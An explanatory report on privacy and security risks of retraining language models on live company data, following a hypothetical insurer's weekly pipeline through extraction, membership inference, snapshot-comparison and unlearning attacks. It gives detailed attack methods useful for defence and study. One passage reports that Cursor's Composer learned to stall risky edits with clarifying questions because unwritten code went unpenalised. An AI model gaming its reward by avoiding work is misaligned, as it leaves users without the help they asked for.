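# Security risks of retraining AI models on live enterprise data and of multi-component AI pipelines

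## How models are retrained on live data and what surrounds them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model assigns a high probability to the training text. Many organisations train a finished model further on their own support tickets, emails, documents and user ratings, and repeat this when new material comes in. This material is live data, meaning data that a business continually produces in daily operation, rather than a fixed dataset that somebody has reviewed. The retrained model runs inside a pipeline of separate programs, which pass data, files and credentials (passwords and access keys) to one another.

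Both practices enlarge an organisation's attack surface, the points where an attacker could put something into a system, get something out of it or interfere with how it runs. Many of those points lie on trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts with different owners, privileges or levels of trust. A customer's email crosses a trust boundary when it arrives in a company inbox, as does a file when an engineer downloads it from a public website onto a company server.

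### Four ways to use company data

*Position*, a Microsoft paper on access control in company AI (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), defines fine-tuning as further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of inputs paired with the outputs the company wants, such as a customer's question and a good reply. For each pair, the training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each word of the reply, adds these values up, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total. After many such steps, the model writes more like the company's staff and has learned some of what they know.

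Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many firms keep the original weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a large weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 for it holds 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. Engineers can store and swap adapters as small files, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes openly sharing these files as common. The survey treats adapters as a form of fine-tuning, since they also change the numbers the model computes with.

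Preference tuning trains a model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The company data used here consists of people's judgements, or actions that stand in for them. For example, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, suggests the programmer's next edit and records whether the programmer accepts it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the scoring, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and staying silent scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training the model to score higher, which is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), therefore teaches it to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

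Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not change the model's weights. When someone asks a question, a search program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The documents stay in their own store, each with an access control list (the people and groups allowed to read it), and a deleted document cannot be retrieved for the next question. Weights have no such list for each training document, so Microsoft's tuning product has to restrict access to a tuned model as a whole.

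Practitioners disagree about when training is worthwhile. As a rule of thumb, Sequoia Capital's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models* recommends retrieval for facts that change often, supervised fine-tuning for output in the wrong form, preference tuning for matters of taste, and reinforcement learning where the model is weak at the task itself. Bhatt and colleagues, who work for a company that sells tuning, favour training more strongly. They hold that fine-tuning embeds domain knowledge more effectively than retrieval does and lowers the cost of each answer by shortening the input. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, calls fine-tuning expensive and difficult and suggests that retrieval may be enough. It adds that a retrieval store needs the same protection as training data, because both influence what the model writes.

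The software company Intercom trains models for its customer-support assistant, Fin, on records of past conversations. Doyle's *AI model training and fine-tuning* lists the typical contents of a record as the conversation, attributes such as its date, and any help articles that Fin retrieved while answering. So a document that a company supplied only for retrieval may become training material for the next version.

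### Why firms retrain repeatedly

The most obvious reason to retrain a model is that the business changes. Prices move, products come and go, and a model trained on older data gives outdated answers. Microsoft advises companies using Copilot Tuning, which lets them train a model on their own documents without writing code, to monitor real use, gather feedback and keep refining the model. The old model stays in service while a new one trains, and evaluation results determine whether the new one is fit to publish. Microsoft also lists learning from user feedback among the uses of reinforcement learning in the product. The law can also require retraining. Microsoft tells customers that they must retrain a model if someone whose data went into it makes a valid deletion request under European data-protection law or a similar law.

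Microsoft announced that it would pause new tuning in Copilot Tuning by 20 August 2026 and move the feature to Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, with general release to begin in December, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the IT firm itelio's copy of the notice to administrators. Microsoft is moving towards more frequent learning. Its *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a system, in private preview since June, that applies reinforcement learning to a customer's own workflows and improves "as it learns from each interaction". Microsoft reports that successful task completion in its own human-resources work rose from 13% to 87%, but doesn't say how many tasks there were or how they were scored.

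Cursor retrained its model most often, and for a different reason. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, but users are harder to simulate than computers, so Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported in March 2026 that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. Software in the editor turned users' behaviour into scores, and data pipelines carried billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction to the training program, which adjusted all the model's weights. The team then tested the new version and put it live if it had not become noticeably worse.

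The process was hurried because this type of reinforcement learning works best when the model being trained is the one that produced the answers, so every update makes older data less useful. Edits that users kept rose by 2.28% compared with the previous version, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and a firm would only pursue them this way if it had an enormous number of users and could repeat the process cheaply. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product took the name Grok Build at the end of November 2026.

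There is also a commercial argument for retraining. Microsoft's *The signals loop* argues that as base models become interchangeable, products will compete on how well they learn from use, and that LoRA and similar methods have made this learning affordable. Its examples include Dragon Copilot, an assistant for doctors that Microsoft keeps refining with customer feedback. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it sells the tools, but a weekly retraining schedule is no longer unusual. It falls between Cursor's five hours and the release every few months that Jackson and colleagues described as normal for the industry in 2025.

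### One ticket through the pipeline

A hypothetical insurer retrains its support assistant every week on 40,000 customer tickets, a practice close to Intercom's. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, Fin resolves almost two million issues a week, about fifty times the insurer's volume, and nearly all English chat and email conversations run on a model that Intercom trained itself. The insurer trains on all its tickets, while Intercom leaves out conversations between customers and human staff and excludes several groups of clients, including those whose data it hosts in the EU or Australia.

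On Tuesday a customer emails her insurer about a burst pipe. She gives her name, policy number and bank account, mentions that she was in hospital when it happened, and attaches the plumber's invoice. The ticket system stores all of this and the staff reply. On Friday night the export job, a scheduled program with an access key that lets it read every ticket, copies the week's 40,000 tickets.

A cleaning program then removes duplicates and replaces personal details with placeholders. Software can search for a bank account number by its fixed format, but the remark about the hospital has no such format. Next, contractors label each ticket with its subject and whether the reply was good, and the customer's own star rating is recorded alongside their labels. The labelled ticket then joins those of earlier weeks in the training store. By now the email exists in several copies. Copilot Tuning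 also works from a stored copy of company content, which Microsoft keeps in an isolated area for each customer, according to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

On Saturday the training cluster, a group of machines with AI chips, loads a base model that the insurer once downloaded from a public website. The cluster adds last week's adapter, trains it further on the new tickets and saves the result in the model registry, a catalogue of model versions. Staff test the new version on Sunday. If it passes, it becomes the week's snapshot, or released version, and on Monday morning the model server loads it and starts answering requests.

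Those requests arrive through a gateway, a program that routes the insurer's traffic to AI models and usually holds the access keys for them. The assistant, the program that customers see, sits in front of the gateway. When a customer asks on Wednesday whether his policy covers water damage, the assistant fetches the policy and two help articles, sends them with the question through the gateway, and shows him the answer. The logs record the question, the documents, the answer and his rating, and on Friday night the export job collects that conversation too.

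Each of these programs is a component, a part of the pipeline that runs separately. The table lists who can write to each component, directly or through another one, and what an intruder would find there.

| Component | Who can write to it | Secrets it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Anyone who emails support; support staff | Names, bank and health details, attachments |
| Export job | Data engineers | A key that reads every ticket; a key to the training store |
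| Cleaning program | Data engineers; makers of the software libraries it uses | Raw tickets while it runs |
| Labelling tool | Contractors; customers, through their ratings | Cleaned tickets; contractors' logins |
| Training store | Cleaning and labelling programs; data engineers | Many weeks of cleaned tickets |
| Training cluster | Machine-learning engineers; makers of the training software | Tickets, weights, keys to the store and the registry |
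| Model registry | Training cluster; engineers; publisher of the base model | Every past and present snapshot |
| Model server | Operations staff; whoever can change the registry | Current weights; customers' questions while it answers |
| Gateway | Administrators; any program that sends it requests | Keys to the insurer's own and outside models |
| Assistant | Customers, by typing; staff who edit help articles | A key that looks up policies |
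| Logs | Assistant, gateway and server, and through them customers | Whole conversations, fetched documents, sometimes stray keys |

Programmers normally test ordinary software with made-up data and keep real records in the live system, where security is strongest. OWASP points out that model training, by contrast, needs real data, so the sensitive records sit in the development environment, where outside software libraries also run. Continuous training further blurs the line between the two environments, because part of the training data builds up in the live system. OWASP advises keeping data collection, data preparation and training in separate areas, and giving access to each only to the people who need to work there.

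Li and colleagues group attackers by what they can access, and the four groups fit the insurer's map fairly well. The first group can only slip examples into the training data, which at the insurer requires just an email address. The second can change the weights directly, for instance in the registry. The third publishes a tampered adapter and waits for someone to download it. The fourth can only upload data to a hosted tuning service and observe the results, which would apply if the insurer rented its training from a provider.

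Real pipelines often have more parts than this one. Fin, for example, consists of nine models, including separate ones for searching for articles, ranking them, deciding when to call in a human and classifying a customer's reply as positive or negative feedback.

### What changes compared with a frozen model

If the insurer had instead rented a fixed, general-purpose model and sent it questions through a single interface, the system would still have an attack surface, because outsiders could type anything they liked and someone could steal the access key. But customers' input would not alter the model, the weights would contain none of the insurer's tickets, and the results of a thorough test before launch would remain valid until the provider changed the model.

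With weekly retraining, outsiders write some of the training data. This is partly true of every language model, since developers train base models on text from the public web. Li and colleagues treat that case separately because the attacker needs quite different resources. The insurer's customers can add to the training data directly, since a message sent to a known address on Tuesday goes into a known training run on Saturday.

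The weights also carry private data. The cleaning program removes only what it recognises, and the model is trained on the rest, including the hospital stay. Microsoft's instruction to retrain after a deletion request makes sense only if some of a person's data can remain in the model after the original file is deleted. Every copy of the snapshot, in the registry or on the server, therefore needs much the same protection as the tickets.

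Somebody has to check each update before the next one is due. Tests like Cursor's measure whether performance has dropped on tasks the team thought of beforehand. Jackson and colleagues caught one fault through monitoring instead: Composer had begun to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the scoring never penalised code that the model had not written. The insurer has only a weekend for its checks, but reading each week's 40,000 tickets at a minute per ticket would take 667 hours, or seventeen people working full time for a week.

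## How private records come out of a fine-tuned model

Because fine-tuning raises the probability of every token it trains on, it can also teach a model to repeat private details. Suppose one of the insurer's staff writes to a customer, "I'll ring you this afternoon on", followed by the customer's ten-digit phone number. Before fine-tuning, the model gives each correct digit a probability of about 10%, because all ten digits are about equally likely, so the whole number has a probability of about one in ten billion. If fine-tuning raises each of those probabilities to 90%, the model will write the full number after those words about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of ten). The insurer only wanted the model to learn the friendly phrasing, but the training objective also rewards the model for predicting the phone number.

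Private records can come out of a fine-tuned model because it has memorised them. Savine (2024) points out in *AI Safety*, a thesis on fine-tuning with medical text, that in theory the best way to minimise the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) is to memorise the next token after every passage in the training set. Base models mostly avoid this because developers train them on enormous amounts of text, most of it only once. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, and training often goes through them several times.

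Fine-tuning corrects a model most strongly on rare strings. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) explains that a training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "afternoon" a probability of 95%, the increase is proportional to 0.05. If it gave the correct digit a probability of 10%, the increase is proportional to 0.9, which is eighteen times as large. Training therefore corrects the model most on the least predictable parts of a ticket, which include names, dates and account numbers.

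### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. Usually, the attacker knows the words that came before the secret (the prefix), gives them to the model and lets it continue. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a base model whose training data is public. For each of 1,000 passages that occur only once in that data, they gave the model the first 50 tokens, generated 20 continuations and kept the most likely one. It matched the true next 50 tokens exactly in about 51% of cases. The benchmark's passages were chosen to be fairly easy to extract, so this isn't the rate for average text. The same attack worked better on larger models, succeeding on 20% of passages with a model a tenth as big and on 71% with one of 6 billion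 parameters.

Membership inference means working out whether a record the attacker already has was in a model's training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on letters from its patients, anyone who can show that a letter was in the training data has shown that its writer was a patient.

The obvious test is to see whether the model has a low loss on the record, but this works badly. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SOFT*, note that a common sentence the model never trained on can have a lower loss than an unusual one it did train on. Attackers therefore compare two models. They compute the loss of each token under a reference model, normally the base model before fine-tuning, and subtract the loss under the fine-tuned model. A large drop suggests that the record was in the training data. (Last week's snapshot can also serve as the reference, which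 is a problem for firms that retrain often.)

Fine-tuning lowers a model's loss only slightly more on its training texts than on similar new ones. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on 10,000 educational texts. The loss per token fell by an average of 0.393 for those texts and 0.331 for similar texts the model had never seen. Most of the drop comes from learning the subject. For example, a model trained on insurance tickets gets better at predicting "excess" and "claimant" in every ticket, including new ones.

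Better attacks are designed to filter this out. Chen and colleagues compare the two models over short windows of text and count how many windows suggest membership, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the result. Ilić and colleagues look only at tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. They divide the total increase in log-probability since the base model by the total decrease. This ratio should be higher for a record the model trained on than for an unseen text.

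Researchers judge such attacks by their true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of training records the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly flags. Suppose an attacker holds 10,000 emails and the insurer trained on 100 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. If it also flags 80 of the 100 training emails, nearly half of the flagged emails were in the training data. If it flags only 5 of them, 99 of the 104 flagged emails were not in the training data, so the attacker has learned very little.

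Many papers also give the AUC, which is the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. An attack can have a high AUC and still be of little practical use. Chen and colleagues' method averaged 0.839 across eleven datasets but found only 14.6% of training records at a 1% false positive rate. The best earlier attack they tested found 5.2%.

### The Enron phone numbers

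Al Sahili and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to what the insurer does. They used emails from Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001, which privacy researchers often use as a stand-in for private company mail. The training set combined 14,500 ordinary emails with 2,000 distinct emails that each contained a phone number. Of those 2,000, the team included 1,000 once and split the rest into four groups of 250, which appeared two, three, four and five times respectively.

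The team then trained adapters on two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for three passes over the data. The adapters had rank 16 and covered all the main weight matrices in each layer. To attack a model, the team gave it the text that came before a phone number and took the most likely token at each step. An attempt succeeded only if every digit was right.

The table shows the share of phone numbers recovered, by how many copies of the email were in the training data.

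| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The dip for Llama between three and four copies is seven phone numbers out of 250 and is probably noise. The label "one copy" is slightly misleading because training made three passes over the data, so each model was trained on a single-copy number three times and on a five-copy number fifteen times.

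An attacker can also tell fairly well which recovered numbers are correct. Ranking them by the probability the model assigned to each placed a correct number above an incorrect one about 91% of the time for both models. More elaborate membership tests hardly improved on that.

The team gives no figure for how many of these numbers the two models could produce before fine-tuning. Enron's emails have been public for two decades, so the base models may already have been trained on them. Some numbers may also have been easy to guess, since colleagues in one office often share the first six digits. Fine-tuning may therefore not account for all of the 33.5% and 44.8%. The effect of repetition is stronger evidence that fine-tuning played a part. If the groups were otherwise alike, four extra copies added 40 percentage points for Llama and 50 for Qwen, and only fine-tuning could have caused that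 increase.

### One customer's number in five tickets

The insurer's customer with the burst pipe will probably write more than once. She emails on Tuesday, asks for news on Wednesday and sends a second invoice on Thursday, each time with her phone number in the signature. Staff repeat the number when they arrange to call her. By Friday night five tickets may contain it, but the 74% to 94% in the last column of the table is not necessarily the chance that the model will reveal it.

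The Enron result can't be applied directly to the customer's five tickets. The experiment repeated whole emails, so the same words preceded the number each time, whereas the tickets all differ. Varied contexts might weaken the link between any one prefix and the number, or they might teach the model to connect the number with her name. The experiment can't show which would happen.

Whether the model is directly trained to predict a phone number also depends on who wrote it. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that supervised fine-tuning commonly scores the model only on the reply, so it would not be directly trained to predict a number that appears only in the customer's signature. It would be trained to predict the number after "I'll ring you this afternoon on", because a member of staff wrote that in the reply.

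The attacker also needs a prefix to prompt the model with, and a stranger doesn't have the text of the customer's correspondence. Her plumber may have some of it if she copied him in, and so may the insurer's own employees. But support staff tend to write from templates, so anyone who has received a reply from the insurer knows how its emails begin and might need only to add a name.

The insurer trains on 40,000 tickets a week, and each record leaves less of a trace in the model when there is more training data. When Ilić and colleagues enlarged a training set from 10,000 texts to 250,000, the AUC of their attack on an adapter fell from 0.870 to 0.724. But a company would probably use a larger model than the ones in the Enron experiment, and larger models usually memorise more. The insurer can safely conclude that a single ticket is sometimes enough, but because these two effects oppose each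 other, it would have to attack its own model to measure how often.

### Do adapters leak less?

The Enron result seems to conflict with other researchers' finding that adapters protect training data rather well. Ilić and colleagues trained each of three models twice on 10,000 BBC news texts from the XSum dataset, once by adjusting all the weights (full fine-tuning) and once with an adapter. The table shows how many training texts their attack detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

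| Model | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The adapter on the smallest model leaked almost nothing, since the attack's 1.5% detection rate is close to the 1% that guessing would give. That figure doesn't hold for adapters in general. The advantage shrinks from a factor of 55 to a factor of 6 as models grow, and it depends heavily on the data. On AG News, a set of short news items, the same attack detected 46.7% of the texts used to train a Llama-2 adapter.

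In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) studied extraction and got an even more reassuring result. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and ran a plagiarism detector on 1,000 samples from each model. With full fine-tuning and 20 copies of each paper, the detector flagged more than half of the samples as paraphrases of training text. With adapters, it flagged almost none, regardless of the number of copies. Adapters still did well on a looser test, which measured how similar in meaning each sample was to its closest training text.

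Neither repetition nor the number of training passes explains why an adapter yielded almost nothing in that experiment but a third or more of single-copy phone numbers in the Enron one. Wang and Li used up to 20 copies and ten passes, while the Enron team got its 33.5% and 44.8% with one copy and three passes.

The attacker's knowledge explains much of the difference between these results. Wang and Li gave the model only a marker for the start of a text and let it generate text freely. A model could have memorised thousands of phone numbers and still not produce one of the right emails in 1,000 attempts. The Enron team supplied the exact words that preceded each number. Wang and Li say that stronger extraction attacks might get more out of adapters.

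The rest of the difference comes largely from what each team counted. A plagiarism detector looks for passages that resemble a training text, so it would not flag an email that was entirely new except for one real phone number. Membership inference can also miss a memorised phone number. Ilić and colleagues tested adapters on Enron emails too, again with rank 16 and three passes, and detected only 1.8% to 3.4% of training texts at a 1% false positive rate. Their attack has to distinguish a 128-token stretch of email from similar stretches the model never saw, and ten memorised digits barely change the score of a whole email. The phone number attack only needs the model to output the right digits. Full fine-tuning of a very small model gave 1.7% on the same emails, so the low detection rates probably have more to do with Enron's emails than with adapters.

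Training settings matter as well, though the studies disagree about how much:

- **Which matrices the adapter covers.** Savine found that adapting a model's value matrices gave an AUC of 0.80, against 0.68 for its query matrices, with the same number of trained weights. (Both belong to the attention mechanism, which lets the model draw on earlier words.) Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, adapted only query and key matrices and got results no better than guessing on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, but 0.79 on Llama-2-7B. The Enron team adapted everything.
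- **Rank.** Savine saw leakage rise with rank and level off at around 50. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), an increase from rank 8 to rank 64 left the total amount of personal data that came out unchanged, while the number of distinct items rose by 21% to 35%.
- **Speed of learning.** The Enron team used twice the learning rate of Ilić and colleagues and updated the adapter after every 4 examples instead of every 16. Both choices probably helped the model to memorise.

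Resolving the dispute requires an extraction test on the same data with and without an adapter. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which trained models on records that pair names with ID numbers and measured how much of a record an attack could extract. After 20 passes over the data, the adapter had memorised the records about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Twenty passes is a lot, and records that pair a name with an ID encourage memorisation, but the finding is consistent with the Enron result. An adapter gives decent protection against somebody who samples from the model at random or wants to know whether a document was in the training data, especially if the model is small. The insurer shouldn't rely on it against somebody who has the first half of an email and wants the rest.

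Stopping training early also reduces the risk, though much of the exposure occurs in the first pass. When Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, their attack detected 54.1% of training texts after one pass and 90.2% after three. Lu and colleagues found that with a constant learning rate, the records a model trains on last are the most exposed, because fewer later updates overwrite them. If the insurer's program read its tickets in date order, Friday's customers would be more exposed than Monday's.

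Hiding the model's token probabilities at the gateway seems to give little protection. Lu and colleagues' attack on a fully fine-tuned medical model had an AUC of 0.94 with the probabilities and 0.91 with only the text.

### Removing duplicates and personal details

The insurer's cleaning program already removes duplicates, which probably reduces the leak without stopping it. Based on the Enron figures, reducing five copies of an email to one would lower the share of numbers recovered from 73.6% to 33.5% on Llama and from 94.4% to 44.8% on Qwen. This is an estimate, because Al Sahili and colleagues compared groups of emails and didn't test a duplicate remover.

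In practice the benefit would often be smaller, because a program that looks for identical documents catches a ticket exported twice but misses five different emails with the same signature. Email threads also repeat text, since each reply tends to quote the ones before it. To deal with the burst-pipe customer, the program would have to compare passages instead of whole tickets, and count how many tickets contain each phone number or account number.

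Zhang and colleagues reword records instead of changing the number of copies. Their method trains the model briefly, uses the loss to pick out the records most exposed to membership inference, and replaces those with paraphrases before the real training starts. This makes it harder to show that a particular text was in the data, but a paraphrase that kept a customer's phone number would still teach the model that number.

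Scrubbing removes personal details from the training data before fine-tuning. In the version that *PATCH* (2025) uses as a baseline, a name-recognition program marks names, locations and mentions of race, and a placeholder replaces each one. If a scrubbing program finds every copy of a phone number, the model can't learn the number from that training run, but it can still learn any details the program misses.

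Details with a fixed format are easy to remove. *CTIGuardian* (2025) tested the scrubbing of a model's answers, not of its training data, using GPT-4o mini to remove sensitive details from the output of models fine-tuned on reports about cyberattacks. GPT-4o mini caught every email address and IP address in both datasets tested, but missed 5% to 7% of software version numbers. Version numbers are harder to recognize because "4.2" could also be a price or a section of a contract.

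Even a scrubber with a low miss rate can leave many private details in the training data. Suppose each of the insurer's 40,000 weekly tickets contains one phone number and the scrubber finds 98% of them. That leaves 800 numbers in the training data. At the Enron rates for a single copy, someone with the right prefixes could recover between 268 and 358 of them, and another 800 would enter the training data the following week. The real rates could be well above or below Enron's, for the reasons already given. The insurer still needs to know how many details its scrubber misses each week, as well as the percentage it catches.

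Aggressive scrubbing can remove useful information. A program that removes every surname may delete "Flood" from a claim about a flood, so *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four scrubbing designs on how many ordinary business terms they preserve as well as how much personal data they catch. Training on scrubbed data can also make a model worse at some tasks. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that scrubbing medical and legal datasets before fine-tuning lowered general test scores only modestly. However, the models became much worse at tasks that legitimately involve personal details, such as editing a document with names in it, because they wrote placeholders instead. The insurer's assistant might write "[PHONE]" in a message where the customer's phone number should be.

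Scrubbing also leaves in the events that a record describes. With her name, policy number and bank account removed, the customer's ticket still describes a pipe that burst while she was in hospital, and probably gives the date and what the plumber charged. A neighbour who had seen the plumber's van that week could work out who she was and learn about her hospital stay, even though the ticket had passed every automatic check.

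## What each new version of a model reveals

Whatever the scrubber misses goes into Saturday's training run. On Monday the insurer releases a new version that differs from last week's mainly because of the new tickets. Anyone who can query both versions can look for text that the new one predicts much better than the old one, and that text probably comes from the week's tickets. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) describes this attack. Extraction from a single version usually starts from words the attacker already knows, and membership inference needs the whole record, but an attacker with two versions can sometimes recover text without knowing any of it beforehand.

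### Scoring a phrase and searching for it

The attack gives each phrase a differential score. For every token, the attacker takes its probability under the new model M′, given the tokens before it, and subtracts its probability under the old model M. The score of a phrase is the sum over its tokens:

DS = Σ [M′(tᵢ) − M(tᵢ)]

The relative differential score divides each difference by the old probability before adding:

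relative DS = Σ [M′(tᵢ) − M(tᵢ)] / M(tᵢ)

Suppose several of the week's tickets mention a "Moorfield boiler recall", and each word is one token.

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moorfield | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| boiler | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 3.50 |
| recall | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Whole phrase | | | 1.23 | 8.17 |

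"Moorfield" adds almost nothing to the plain score because the new model still gives it a low probability, but it adds 3 to the relative score because that probability quadrupled. The Microsoft team found that the relative score was less affected by random differences between two separately trained models.

The attacker still has to find the phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens there are 10,000 trillion possible four-token phrases, far too many to score. The team used beam search, which builds phrases one token at a time and drops the weak ones along the way:

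1. Score all 10,000 tokens as possible first words.
2. Extend each one with every token in the vocabulary, and keep the 5,000 pairs with the highest scores.
3. Extend those pairs in the same way, and keep the best 2,500 triples.
4. Continue, halving the number each time, until the phrases are long enough.

A model returns the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once, so a search for four-token phrases takes only about 17,500 queries to each snapshot. However, the search may discard a phrase that begins with unrevealing tokens before reaching the revealing ones.

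The team tested this on a small network trained on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. They retrained it from scratch on the same comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. That phrase occurred six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit comments. An equivalent search on the new network alone did not rank the phrase in the top 10,000, and the attacker had to supply "Turkey searched an" to get it into the top 100.

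Even the two-snapshot search missed the phrase when given no starting word. It found "Israel allows freedom of religion", which occurred three times, only when given the first two words. Unprompted searches were better at revealing the subject of the new data. After an update with messages from a hockey newsgroup, they produced phrases like "Minnesota North Stars playoff".

The insurer probably makes the problem worse by continuing to train its adapter from the old weights instead of retraining from scratch. The team compared the two methods after planting a made-up phrase in the new data. The phrase scored about 3.0 out of a possible 5 with retraining and between 3.3 and 3.6 with continued training.

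### The public base model as the earlier version

An outsider who has never had access to last week's snapshot can instead use the base model, which anyone can download from the same public website the insurer used. The comparison then covers all the data the insurer has trained on, not just one week's data.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The method generates text from the base and fine-tuned models together, and by default it weights each token by its fine-tuned probability squared, divided by its base probability. If fine-tuning raised the probability of a drug's name from 0.01 to 0.2 and left an ordinary word at 0.4, the name would get a weight of 0.2² / 0.01 = 4 and the ordinary word 0.4² / 0.4 = 0.4. The drug's name would then be ten times as likely as the ordinary word, whereas under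 the fine-tuned model alone it would be half as likely.

The team used adapters for four models, with a separate adapter for each of five sets of documents about invented facts, such as a fictitious drug approval. For each of the 20 combinations, they generated 50 texts with either no prompt or a one-word prompt such as "The". One AI model summarised the texts and another graded the summary. The average grade was at least 4 out of 5 for 16 of the 20 combinations, and a 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the training data. Without the comparison to the base model, the largest model's average grade fell from 3.49 to 1.82.

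These training sets repeated a few facts across many documents, whereas the insurer's tickets describe thousands of separate problems. The method also picked up Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a recurring character in the AI-written documents. She appeared in 56% of the documents about the drug approval and in 48% of the texts generated from the models trained on them. At the insurer, the method would be likely to reveal the name of an employee who signs hundreds of replies, but the experiment gives much less reason to expect it to reveal the details of a customer who wrote once.

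### How deletion can expose a record

When a customer asks the insurer to delete her tickets and the insurer trains a replacement model without them, the training data for the two models differs only by those tickets. If somebody has kept the old version, the attacker can compare the two models and look for text that the new one predicts worse.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this with full retraining, which many researchers regard as the safest form of deletion. They fine-tuned a base model on a whole dataset, then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it again without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the beginning of each deleted text and chose each next token by this formula:

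log q = log p_after + w (log p_before − log p_after)

With w = 2, this is the old probability squared, divided by the new one. Brzozowski and colleagues use the same calculation, with fine-tuning data in place of the deleted data. The table shows how many deleted texts the attacker completed word for word.

| Data and model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
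| BBC news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Simulated patient notes | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Deletion worked well against attackers who had only the new version. Those with the old version could already recover many of the texts, and also having the new one raised the share they recovered by 5 to 12 percentage points. So the customer is right to ask for deletion, but she gets its full benefit only if the old copies are deleted too. The insurer's model registry keeps every past snapshot so that engineers can go back to one if an update fails. Deleting the affected snapshots would protect her, but engineers could no longer go back to them.

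Retraining is expensive, so developers often use a form of machine unlearning that adjusts the existing weights until the model predicts the unwanted text badly. This leaves a much clearer trace than retraining does. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack on unlearning that needs the weights of both versions of the model but no part of the deleted text. A language model stores a table with a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and in most of the models tested, unlearning changed only the rows of tokens that occurred in the deleted text. The attacker compares the two versions' tables to get a list of those tokens, then searches for sequences of them that are likely under the old version but not the new one.

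On Llama-2-7B, the attack rebuilt 90% to 96% of the deleted texts word for word when the developer removed eight at a time, and 71% to 74% when the developer removed 128. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, the attack recovered 51% of the texts from the weights and 27.5% from output probabilities alone after unlearning, compared with 5% after full retraining. Full retraining is the better choice, though Wu and colleagues found that it protects less well against someone who knows how a text begins.

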